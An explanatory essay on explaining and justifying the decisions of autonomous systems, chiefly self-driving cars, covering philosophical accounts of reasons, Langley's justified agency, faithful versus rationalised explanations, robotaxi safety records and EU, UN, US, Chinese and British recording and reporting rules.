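# Explaining and Justifying the Decisions of Autonomous Systems

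## What is the difference between explaining and justifying an autonomous system's decision?

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, drone or household robot, that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. When such a machine does something surprising or harmful, people want to know why it did that and whether it was the right thing to do. An explanation is information that lets a person understand why the system did what it did. A justification shows that the decision was right, or at least permissible, given the norms that apply and the evidence available.

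Researchers do not use the two words consistently. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey article for the view, shared by many AI researchers, that a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good, and may or may not do so by describing how the system reached it. Others in AI use "justification" for a type of explanation that gives the rationale behind each step of an inference. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) follows that usage and adds that ethicists generally distinguish the two notions. The ethicists' usage is safer here because a complete trace of a machine's inferences can still end in a bad decision. The distinction also applies in law, where, as *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (2013) points out, people can often explain an illegal act that they cannot justify.

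### From sensing to braking

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a self-driving car on a city street. In the conventional design, a chain of separate software modules handles the response. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. The localisation module works out where the car is on the road. The perception module uses the sensor data to identify and locate nearby objects, including the pedestrian 25 metres ahead. The prediction module estimates that the pedestrian will be in the car's lane within two seconds. The planning module compares carrying on, swerving and braking against the goals of the trip and the rules of the road, and selects braking. The control module converts that choice into pressure on the brakes.

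Each module passes its output to the next in a form that engineers can log and read. If the car brakes for no reason, they can check the list of detected objects, find a pedestrian who was not there, and trace the fault to the perception module. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names this ability to pinpoint the faulty module as the design's main advantage. The same handovers are also its weakness. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how later stages amplify perception errors, and how hand-built interfaces and rules fail in rare situations that nobody planned for.

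An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one neural network, which maps sensor data directly to a path or to steering and braking commands. Engineers train it by imitation, on recordings of human driving, or by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and a reward signal strengthens the successful ones. This avoids losing information in handovers between stages, but it also leaves no list of objects to inspect afterwards. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) reports that engineers therefore often struggle to find the source of an error or justify the model's decision. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys "modular end-to-end" systems, which try to combine the two approaches by keeping recognisable stages inside a network that learns as a whole.

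Another response has been to add language. Without it, according to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), an end-to-end model offers no principled way to inspect its internal reasoning. A driving VLA model (for vision-language-action) is one neural network that takes in camera images and produces both text and a driving path. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

$$a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta)),$$

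where $x$ is everything the model receives at time $t$ (images, instructions, the car's own speed), $F$ is a large vision-language network with learned weights $\theta$, and $H$ is the "head" that turns the internal state of $F$ into an action $a_t$. In some models $H$ is the text generator itself, and the path comes out as a string of tokens. In others $H$ is a separate component that computes the path as numbers.

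NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a current model with a separate head. Its two-billion-parameter backbone writes out a chain of causes, and a separate "action expert" generates the path. To save computation, the model writes its reasoning only when needed, so there may be no text to consult during routine driving. Even when there is text, the formula doesn't guarantee that it determined the path, since both draw on the same internal state. Whether it does is a question for experiments, which a later section discusses. Smaller driving networks also remain competitive. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters that did better in simulation than two earlier Alpamayo models.

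### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers of action have terms for describing the mistake of confusing explanation with justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration someone acts on. An explanatory reason is whatever makes it possible to understand why the action happened.

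The entry's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates Othello, while the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Nothing counts in favour of killing her, since she is faithful and even infidelity would hardly be a reason for murder.

It is not obvious that a car has motivating reasons. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) leaves open whether a theory of explainable AI should borrow from the human case, and if so, whether it should borrow motivating or explanatory reasons. In a modular car, the contents of the planner's input can stand in for motivating reasons, such as an entry for a pedestrian about to enter the lane and a rule that gives such entries priority. Nobody can point to such an entry in an end-to-end network, which is roughly what it means to call the network opaque.

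Suppose an autonomous car brakes hard on an empty road because its perception system has mistaken a shadow cast by the low sun for a pedestrian. The planner has applied the correct rule to a false input. Engineers who read the logs can explain the braking completely, but they cannot justify it by pointing to a pedestrian, because there was none. Needless braking can also be harmful. MIT News gives the example of a car that brakes inexplicably and blocks the path of an emergency vehicle.

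Some philosophers, however, distinguish objective reasons, which are facts, from subjective reasons, which are beliefs that may make an agent's action reasonable even if they are false. The encyclopedia borrows a case from Judith Thomson in which you flip a light switch at home and, through an unforeseeable coincidence, this burns your neighbour. Given all the facts, you should have left the switch alone, but given what you knew, you did nothing wrong. The same distinction applies to the phantom pedestrian. Braking was permissible on the evidence if every sensor returned something shaped like a person, but not if the lidar showed a clear road and the software gave that no weight. The planner's log is therefore not enough to determine whether the braking was justified. Somebody has to check whether the sensor data supported the log entry.

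Conversely, people can sometimes justify a decision that they cannot explain. If an end-to-end network brakes and the video shows a real pedestrian, anyone who knows the traffic rules can show that braking was right. But the network may have responded to the painted crossing, or to the brake lights of a car in the next lane. The encyclopedia gives a similar human example, in which someone leaves for an appointment at the right time because a stopped clock happens to show the right hour. On one prominent view of what guidance requires, the fact that makes the action correct did not guide it. The difference matters to a passenger because a network that brakes in response to paint might not brake for a pedestrian at an unpainted crossing.

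### Langley's definitions and his hypothesis

The computer scientist Pat Langley brought these ideas together as abilities that engineers might build. He and his colleagues used the term "explainable agency" in 2017, and *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) defined it along with two related terms. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request. It has normative agency if, "to the extent possible, it follows the norms of its society", where norms include laws, orders, informal customs and moral tenets. It has justified agency if it "follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms".

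His leading example is a person who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to the hospital. The driver speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and even drives onto the sidewalk, while taking care not to hit anyone. Afterwards he says that he thought his friend's life was in danger, and that this mattered more than traffic law or politeness. He justifies his driving by ranking one norm above the norms he broke. An explanation alone ("I was in a hurry to reach the hospital") would leave that ranking out. People seem to respond to the ranking when they judge robots, too. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, in which justifications that named the norms a robot had upheld reduced moral disapproval more than explanations alone did, even among people who disagreed with the robot's choice.

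Langley then proposes that any system with explainable agency and normative agency will also exhibit justified agency, without needing any additional mechanisms. Langley insists that this is an empirical claim rather than a consequence of the definitions, because norms might require richer kinds of explanation than goals do. The proposal rests on the intuition that a norm is a kind of goal. A system can plan with "stay off the sidewalk" alongside "reach the hospital", store traces of both in the same memory, and report both through the same question-answering routine.

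However, his formal statement of the claim covers any system that follows norms, while his closing remarks cover only systems that use norms to make decisions. The broader version looks false. A delivery robot whose motor cannot exceed walking pace, in a town where that is the legal limit, would obey the limit and could give true reasons for its choice of route. But if asked why it never goes faster, it would have no norm to cite, because no norm entered into any of its decisions. The same may well be true of a network that stops at red lights because the drivers in its training data stopped.

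The narrower version is much more plausible, and a small working system supports it. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) tries to put justified agency into practice with a simulated shopping robot. The robot's owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. It must never leave the shop holding something unpaid for, and it must leave holding as many of the objects as possible. The severity of a violation is the number of objects for which the robot breaks the rule, and the rule against theft has absolute priority.

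Each outcome is scored as a pair of numbers, the items stolen followed by the items left behind. Buying only the glasses scores (0, 1). Buying the watch and walking out with the glasses scores (1, 0), which is worse because no number of extra items can make up for a theft. When a person asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the program constructs a plan in which it does, scores that plan by the same rules, and reports that it would have broken a more important rule. Buying only the watch also scores (0, 1), so when asked why it bought the glasses, the robot answers that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking a more important rule.

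The robot justifies its action with the same rules it used to choose it, as Langley expected. But its world has two objects and no chance events, and it always acts optimally, so it never has to account for a mistake. Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how to explain a bad outcome that happened by chance, which is a large part of the problem on a road. Langley also wanted researchers to add explanation and norm-following to an existing agent separately, show that each works, then combine them and see whether the agent produces acceptable justifications. The shopping robot had both abilities from the start, so this was not the experiment he asked for.

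Listeners differ in what they find acceptable. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022) gives an example in which software decides whether Alice's phone rings during a meeting. If it rings, her agent can defend the decision by citing norms that phones should always ring for urgent calls and for family. Other people's agents check those norms against their own. Any agent whose own norms don't support the decision rejects the defence and penalises Alice, even though her agent has explained the decision. The hospital driver would have the same problem with a pedestrian who had to jump off the sidewalk.

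Langley's definition also describes an ability of the system, so a system can meet it even when a particular decision is wrong. A car with a norm-based planner could meet it fully while braking for a shadow it mistook for a pedestrian. The car would explain that it braked because pedestrians have priority and one was entering the lane. The norm is sound, but the explanation is no use to the driver who ran into the back of the car, because there was no pedestrian.

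### Faithful accounts and rationalisations

In the earlier example, the end-to-end network brakes because of the painted crossing. Suppose a second program watches the video and writes that the car braked for a pedestrian. This explanation is plausible and fits the traffic rules, but it is wrong about what happened in the network. It is a post hoc rationalisation, a plausible account made up after the fact that need not match what produced the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the decision. An account can be partly faithful if it names a real influence but leaves out a bigger one.

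Langley argues that rationalisations should not count as explanations, even when a system's workings are not interpretable. He wants genuine insight into why the agent acted, because the point of asking is to find out whether the machine shares our aims, and a story composed to sound right would sound right whether or not it did. He objects to the origin of the account rather than its timing, since his own agents also report after the event, but from a record. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) require an agent to store, while it plans and acts, the options it considered and its reasons for preferring one of them. When questioned later, the agent retrieves part of that record and puts it into words.

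A rationalisation seems good enough to justify a single action. If the pedestrian was there, braking was right, whatever the network responded to. But that justification comes from whoever reconstructed the scene, and it gives no grounds for trusting the car's future decisions. Langley also concedes that people's retrospective reports are seldom perfect, so he is holding machines to a stricter standard than drivers. This seems reasonable, because engineers can build a machine to keep a record and cannot do the same for a person.

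Langley's further conclusion, that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice", has held up less well. Motional, a self-driving car company, has worked with MIT on CW-Net, a method that makes a learned driving network decide through concepts people can understand. The final stage acts only on those concepts, so if the car brakes, the concept it reports is the one that triggered the braking. On Motional's description, a deep network can therefore explain its decisions faithfully without the kind of symbolic planner Langley had in mind, though the explanation would be just as faithful if a shadow had activated the concept by mistake.

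## Why should an autonomous system have to give reasons at all?

Researchers on explainable AI have written a great deal about what explanations are and how to program them, but much less about why anyone should demand them, as Jongepier and Keymolen point out in *Explanation and agency*. The usual answers are that engineers need explanations to repair faults, supervisors need them to step in, victims and courts need them to assign responsibility, and affected people need them to contest a decision or plan around it. Each of these arguments supports a different kind of explanation for a different person, and some of the arguments apply to self-driving cars much better than others do.

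### Four people and one braking event

Langer and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want from Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, offer a model of how an explanation is supposed to help. A method supplies information about a system, the information helps a person (the "stakeholder") understand the system better, and that understanding serves one of the person's interests (a "desideratum"). On this model, an accurate explanation can still fail, either because the stakeholder doesn't understand it or because the understanding is of no use to her.

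A stakeholder may want a system to be safe, or may want to be able to tell whether it is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review written for the construction industry, applies this part of the model to the example of a site manager who uses risk-assessment software. Her interest in trustworthy software is partly satisfied once she can judge whether its output is accurate and reliable. An explanation can enable her to judge this without improving the software.

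Suppose that when the car from the previous section brakes hard for a shadow, the driver behind runs into it. Four people ask why it braked.

| Who asks | What they want | An answer that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | To decide whether to stay in the car | The car detected a person who was not there, and has now stopped. |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | To predict what such cars will do when she crosses | These cars stop for anyone entering the lane, and occasionally stop for nothing when the sun is low. |
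| Engineer | To prevent a repeat | The camera software classified a shadow as a person, the lidar showed a clear road, and the software that combines them favoured the camera. |
| Crash investigator | To establish what contributed to the collision, and who was at fault | A time-stamped record of the sensor data, the software version and the braking, with the distance and speed of the car behind. |

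These answers are consistent, but none can replace another. The passenger's answer does not help the engineer, because several faults could produce a false detection. The investigator needs much of the same information as the engineer, but she can't take the company's word for it, so she also needs reason to believe that the record is complete. She must also apply norms, such as the distance the following driver should have kept.

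### Finding faults and stepping in

The simplest argument is that developers ought to repair faults that could hurt someone, and they need explanations that show which fault caused a wrong action. A car may brake needlessly because of a false detection, a bad prediction about a real pedestrian, or an overcautious rule, and each needs a different repair. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2021), engineers and scientists expect to trace an explanation to the model's internal states, and a post hoc rationalisation is not enough.

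This argument is hard to dispute, but its conclusion is modest. A log file that no layperson could read would satisfy it, and it gives nobody outside the company a right to see the file. Engineers can also fix some faults by retraining a network on more examples, without knowing exactly how the network went wrong. Even then, they have to work out that low sun was the problem before they can collect footage of it.

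The argument from oversight applies to systems that depend on a person to catch their mistakes. This person may be a test driver, an operator watching several drones, or a remote assistant like those the robotaxi company Waymo employs to answer its cars' requests for help with unusual scenes. A supervisor can prevent a mistake only if she recognises it in time. The mistake may not show in the vehicle's movements until it is too late, so she needs to know what the system has detected and what it is about to do.

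A test driver needs a short explanation before the car acts. If she saw an empty road and a display reading "pedestrian ahead, braking", she would know that something was wrong. But she may have only a second or two before the collision, and reading the display takes part of that time. Explanations are more useful to a remote assistant whose car has already stopped. The later discussion of perspicuous computing covers the conditions for effective oversight. This argument for explanations doesn't apply to a driverless car in the middle of an emergency, because nobody can step in.

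### Assigning responsibility

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues give a longer argument that begins with the need to blame someone.

1. When a decision made with the help of AI wrongs a person, somebody should bear moral responsibility for it.
2. If the system decides alone, there is often nobody who does.
3. So in many cases the system should only recommend, and a human should decide.
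4. A human is responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the description that matters morally.
5. Without an explanation of the recommendation, she is often not in that position.
6. So she needs an explanation of the recommendation.

The first premise has two reasons behind it. People who expect blame take more care, and a victim of discrimination, unlike a victim of a natural disaster, should have someone she can appropriately be angry with. To support the second premise, Baum and colleagues describe a fully driverless car that kills a pedestrian. The blame might belong to the manufacturer, the lidar supplier or the company that owned the car, and then to some person within that company. Perhaps none of these people could have foreseen the failure. The developers may even have built the best system possible, in which case it is hard to see what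 they did wrong.

The last two premises rest on an example about hiring. Herbert, a human resources manager, reads the applications and puts April, who is Black, among his top three. The company's accredited software leaves her out of its top three. Herbert's reasons for choosing her are good but not conclusive. The software may be biased against Black women, or it may have excluded her because people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so either decision would be arbitrary. If he rejects April, he won't know whether he is discriminating against her.

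Baum and colleagues conclude that the software should give Herbert its motivating reasons, so that he can compare them with his own. In the braking example, such an explanation would cite the phantom pedestrian.

Baum and colleagues argue that even if Herbert and the software usually agree, he needs its reasons in the cases where it might change his mind. Those are the cases where the software is useful, because it adds nothing to his judgment when it agrees with him.

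Baum and colleagues accept that the argument fits hiring much better than driving. They think it may be permissible to let autonomous vehicles decide, leaving nobody directly responsible, if the vehicles prove clearly better than human drivers in some settings and emergencies leave no time to hand over control with an explanation. They reject this for lethal autonomous weapons, where they judge the stakes too high.

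Cars still create a need for explanation after the event. Baum and colleagues mention this as another route to responsibility but do not develop it. An investigation might show that the supplier knew its sensor worked poorly in low sun, or that a manager released the software despite failed tests. Victims need such findings to know whom to blame, but not to receive compensation, since the law can make a vehicle's keeper liable even without fault.

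### Contesting a decision and planning around it

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh begins with the schoolteachers rated by a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009. The city used the ratings to decide whom to fire, but the teachers could find nobody to explain them. Fired teachers therefore could not challenge a mistake, and their colleagues could not work out how to avoid being fired.

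Vredenburgh calls the ability these teachers lacked "informed self-advocacy". It includes having one's interests heard when others make the rules, adjusting one's behaviour to the rules, and holding decision-makers to account for errors. She argues that people have a weighty interest in this ability, that opaque institutions threaten it, that explanations are typically necessary to protect it, and that the burden of providing them is small enough for everyone to accept. Together these premises are meant to establish a right to explanations of both how the rules produce outcomes and what reasons support the rules.

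She limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, employers and lenders. A robotaxi passenger can call another taxi. Pedestrians have to share the street with robotaxis, but the company has no authority over them and doesn't control their livelihoods. The argument would apply much more clearly to a police drone that picked people out for questioning.

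Even so, the part of the argument about planning also applies to traffic. Pedestrians and cyclists constantly adjust to what they expect cars to do. A published account of when a company's cars give way would help them more than an explanation of any single stop.

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg oppose a general right to explanations in *No right to an explanation* (2025). According to a summary by MINT Research, a philosophy research group, they consider such a right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, but accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes. That seems about right for road vehicles, since a car makes many decisions on every trip and hardly anyone has an interest in most of them.

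### Relying on a record instead

Passengers get into taxis without asking how the driver makes decisions. Licensing authorities test whether people can drive but do not require a theory of how they do it. Perhaps a good enough safety record could justify relying on an autonomous car in the same way.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops a view of this kind for computer simulations. It calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who cannot access and check all the steps that would justify its result. Most scientific simulations are opaque to everyone because they involve too many steps. If scientists had to check each step before believing a result, they could believe almost no simulation results.

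Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion with a version of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a reliable machine makes you a good espresso today, so if you still have the machine tomorrow, your next cup will probably be good too. You would have no reason to expect this if a bad machine had made the first cup well by luck. Under their "computational reliabilism", a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even if she cannot follow how it works.

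They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- verification and validation, which check that a program correctly implements its mathematical model and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently constructed models agree
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own

They think much of this extends to other uses of computers, if there are suitable ways to establish reliability. For cars, the argument would be that testing and road data can provide enough evidence of reliability to justify relying on a car, so nobody needs to know its reasons for individual decisions before riding in it.

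Even Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert could sometimes settle a disagreement by going with whichever party has the better track record. They add that track records in hiring are hard to establish, because it is difficult to know whether the company chose the best applicant. Track records are far easier to establish for vehicles, because crashes can be counted.

Computational reliabilism still requires reasons. Traditional reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified even if nobody has shown that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek hold that a researcher who considers a testing method reliable must also be able to say why, since a simulation fed by a faulty random-number generator deserves no trust. For autonomous cars, this means the developer has to justify confidence in the system as a whole, but the car need not give a reason each time it brakes.

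### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Another objection to the demand for reasons is that people could not meet it themselves. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that human decision-making has serious transparency problems. They worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because those critics overestimate how transparent people can be. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a similar diagnosis by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who suspect that people let judges, recruiters and doctors leave some decisions unexplained because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist may sincerely say "I didn't see her" without knowing why he didn't.

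Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that somebody could in principle describe a human or a deep neural network in exact detail, but the description would not make their decisions intelligible. People nevertheless routinely assess each other's decisions by talking about beliefs and desires. You can judge a chess computer's move in the same way, without looking at its code, if you treat the computer as wanting to win and knowing the rules. Zerilli concludes that an explanation in these terms is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, as long as the explanation tracks how the system behaves.

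That condition excludes some attractive explanations. For the network that brakes for painted crossings, "It saw a pedestrian and wanted to avoid her" has the right form but does not track the network's behaviour, because it predicts braking at unpainted crossings too. Engineers could discover this by testing the car at both kinds of crossing, without examining the network's internals. Zerilli's standard is therefore less demanding than Langley's, which requires a record of the reasoning itself, but it still rules out this sort of rationalisation.

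In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the 2019 argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the second premise, which does seem weak, because matching human transparency is enough only if human transparency is itself adequate. People may tolerate opaque human drivers only because they cannot improve them.

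Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. Robotaxis provide some practical reasons to agree. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a software fault is present in every car that runs the same version, so finding its cause once can prevent many crashes. Engineers can also build cars that keep the records Langley asks for, and can rewrite the software afterwards. Networks may also fail in ways that people would not expect from experience, as the one that responds to paint does.

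These are good reasons to ask for better diagnostic information from machines than from people, but much weaker reasons to keep a car off the road until its decisions can be explained. If the car is safer than human drivers, the delay means more people are injured.

### What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

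The human figures come from police reports. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe the peer-reviewed method behind the comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury rate to account for the roughly one-third of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Because the company chose these adjustments, it is important that someone outside it checks them.

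The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of humans, very close to Waymo's own figure.

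In San Francisco the overall rate was only 35% lower than the human rate, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Still, two analyses that defined a crash differently both found a large benefit, which is strong evidence for relying on Waymo's cars where they have driven. This evidence doesn't extend to Waymo's competitors. They don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate how often their cars crash.

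Waymo says that the comparison with human drivers doesn't establish whether its cars are "safe enough". The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a car could beat it and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver. The comparison also excludes freeways, and Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to support statistical conclusions about deaths alone. To judge whether a system is safe enough to release, the company relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Durán and Formanek similarly require reasons for believing that a process is reliable.

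The record also combines many versions of the hardware and software. In Goldman's example, a good espresso today is evidence that tomorrow's will be good only if you keep the same machine. A software update may have the same effect as changing machines. Waymo addresses this by evaluating each release before deploying it, so confidence in a new version rests partly on testing rather than on the miles earlier versions drove.

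### From the average to one decision

Even if the company whose car braked for the shadow had Waymo's safety record, that record would not show that the braking was justified. The average covers very different situations. In Waymo's data, injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, and those with pedestrians were 93% below. Front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below, with 88 where human drivers would have had about 169. Needless braking would tend to cause front-to-rear crashes, although the published totals don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front, or whether it had good reason to brake. If a car braked for nothing and held up an ambulance, the totals would not include the incident unless something hit the car.

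Reliabilists face a related difficulty, called the generality problem. The false belief that a pedestrian was in the road came from the car's perception system, which may be highly reliable overall. The same process can also be described as camera-based detection facing a low sun, which may be quite unreliable. Whether the belief was justified depends on which description is relevant. To choose sensibly between them, somebody has to find out what caused the detection, so the reliabilist still needs an explanation.

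People also ask about an unrepresentative set of decisions. Imagine a fleet that brakes hard 10,000 times, with good reason in 9,900 cases and needlessly in 100. Suppose each justified braking has a probability $p$ of causing a rear-end collision, and each needless one is fifty times as likely to, because the driver behind sees nothing to slow down for. The expected share of collisions that follow needless braking is

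$$\frac{100 \times 50p}{100 \times 50p + 9{,}900 \times p} = \frac{5{,}000}{14{,}900} \approx 0.34.$$

In this invented example, a fleet brakes correctly 99% of the time but is wrong in a third of the cases that reach an investigator, so its overall record is a poor guide to any one of those cases. In court, thirty years without an accident may count in a human driver's favour, but it doesn't settle whether he ran the red light. A passenger deciding whether to get into an autonomous car can reasonably rely on the average, but a driver who hit the car from behind when it braked needs to know whether there was anything in the road.

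## What do laws and standards require?

Laws on autonomous vehicles contain four duties that people often confuse. A duty to record requires the vehicle to store data about what it did. A duty to report requires a company to tell an authority about a crash or fault. A duty of oversight requires that a person be able to follow what the system is doing and intervene. A duty to give reasons requires someone to explain a decision to the person it affected. By late 2026, several large jurisdictions had imposed recording or reporting duties on the companies that make or run self-driving vehicles, and the EU also had some oversight rules for them. European law also contains a duty to give reasons, but lawmakers wrote it for decisions such as credit refusals, and it hardly applies to driving.

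### Recording what the car did

For driverless vehicles in the EU, the main recording rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It governs type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell the vehicle, and has been in force since September 2022. It covers fully automated vehicles that serve a predefined area, travel between fixed points or park themselves. The market for these vehicles is still small. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removed the sales limit for self-parking cars but did not change the recording rules. Vehicles for the other uses are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year.

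The manufacturer must make the driving system record 17 kinds of event, including collisions, system failures, requests to a remote operator, and the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre. For each event, the system stores the date, the GPS position, the time to within one second, the software version and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". The manufacturer must also protect the data against tampering and ensure that investigators can retrieve it after a crash.

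Suppose the car that brakes for a shadow has such a recorder, and the braking counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The record would show when and where the braking began, and some reason for it. But the regulation doesn't define a sufficient reason, so an entry that read "collision risk" would probably comply. The required data include neither the objects the car detected nor its camera images. The manufacturer may well keep the data that would reveal the false detection, but this regulation doesn't require it to. The one-second tolerance could also make it harder for an investigator to match the record with footage from a traffic camera, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second.

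International rules will probably require more. Since 2021, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping has required a recorder that logs when the system is on and when it prompts the driver to take over. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, TRL, a British transport research company, compares this type of device to an aircraft's black box. TRL adds that a log of the system's braking, lighting and signalling would let investigators reconstruct how it responded to other road users.

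UN Regulation 185 extends the recording duty to automated driving in general. The UN's vehicle-rules forum approved the text in June 2026, and UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force in about a month. However, the United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July that gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, so it was not yet law in early December 2026. Countries outside the older UN agreement, such as the United States and China, have a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which they would have to write into their own law.

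The negotiators also discussed recording images. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a correction proposed in April that would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the negotiators amended the recording rules again before the final version in June. If the final rules require the images, an investigator could check whether a pedestrian was in front of the car instead of relying on the software's entry.

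China has its own mandatory recorder standard, GB 44497-2024. Since 1 January 2026, manufacturers have had to meet it when they seek approval for a new type of car with automated driving. The recorder must log time-stamped events and, around a collision, data on the vehicle, the driving system and the surroundings. China is also preparing a broader national regulation, which its representative describes in UN minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs as building on the UN draft and adding more detailed provisions.

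### Reporting crashes to an authority

Because a recorder only stores data, the European Commission requires manufacturers to notify authorities "without delay" of any safety-critical occurrence, such as a collision in which someone needs medical help. Manufacturers have one month to report certain other problems, including a car driving outside the conditions it was designed for. Each year they must also submit totals per hour or kilometre, as evidence that the system performs on the road as it did when the authority approved it. Authorities can ask for the supporting data, but these provisions don't give victims the same power.

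The United States regulates this area mainly by requiring companies to report crashes. Since 2021, the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision. A third amendment took effect in June 2025. According to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. They have longer to report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems.

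The amendment also removed the duty to file updated reports on those serious crashes. Engineers may not find out within five days why a car braked. A company can therefore meet its reporting duty by describing what happened, and need not correct or add to the report once it learns the cause. NHTSA can still open an investigation and demand more information.

In 2026, NHTSA was asking the White House budget office to reinstate its approval of the order's data collection for three years (*Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*). Without a valid approval, US agencies generally cannot penalise anyone for ignoring an information request.

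Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, combines recording, reporting and investigation, but most of it still depends on detailed regulations. A year later the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for full implementation, and planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026. On that timetable, most of the Act's duties do not yet apply. Once they do, ministers will be able to require companies to collect and share data as a condition of authorisation. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information may commit a crime. Specialist inspectors will investigate incidents to prevent more of them, without assigning blame. This arrangement should produce good explanations of crashes, but the inspectors will work for the public rather than for the victim.

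### Letting a person oversee the system

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has the best-known oversight rules. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for "deployers", the organisations that use it, to interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions that include, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. If these articles applied to a robotaxi, the manufacturer would have to give this information to the taxi company but not to the passenger.

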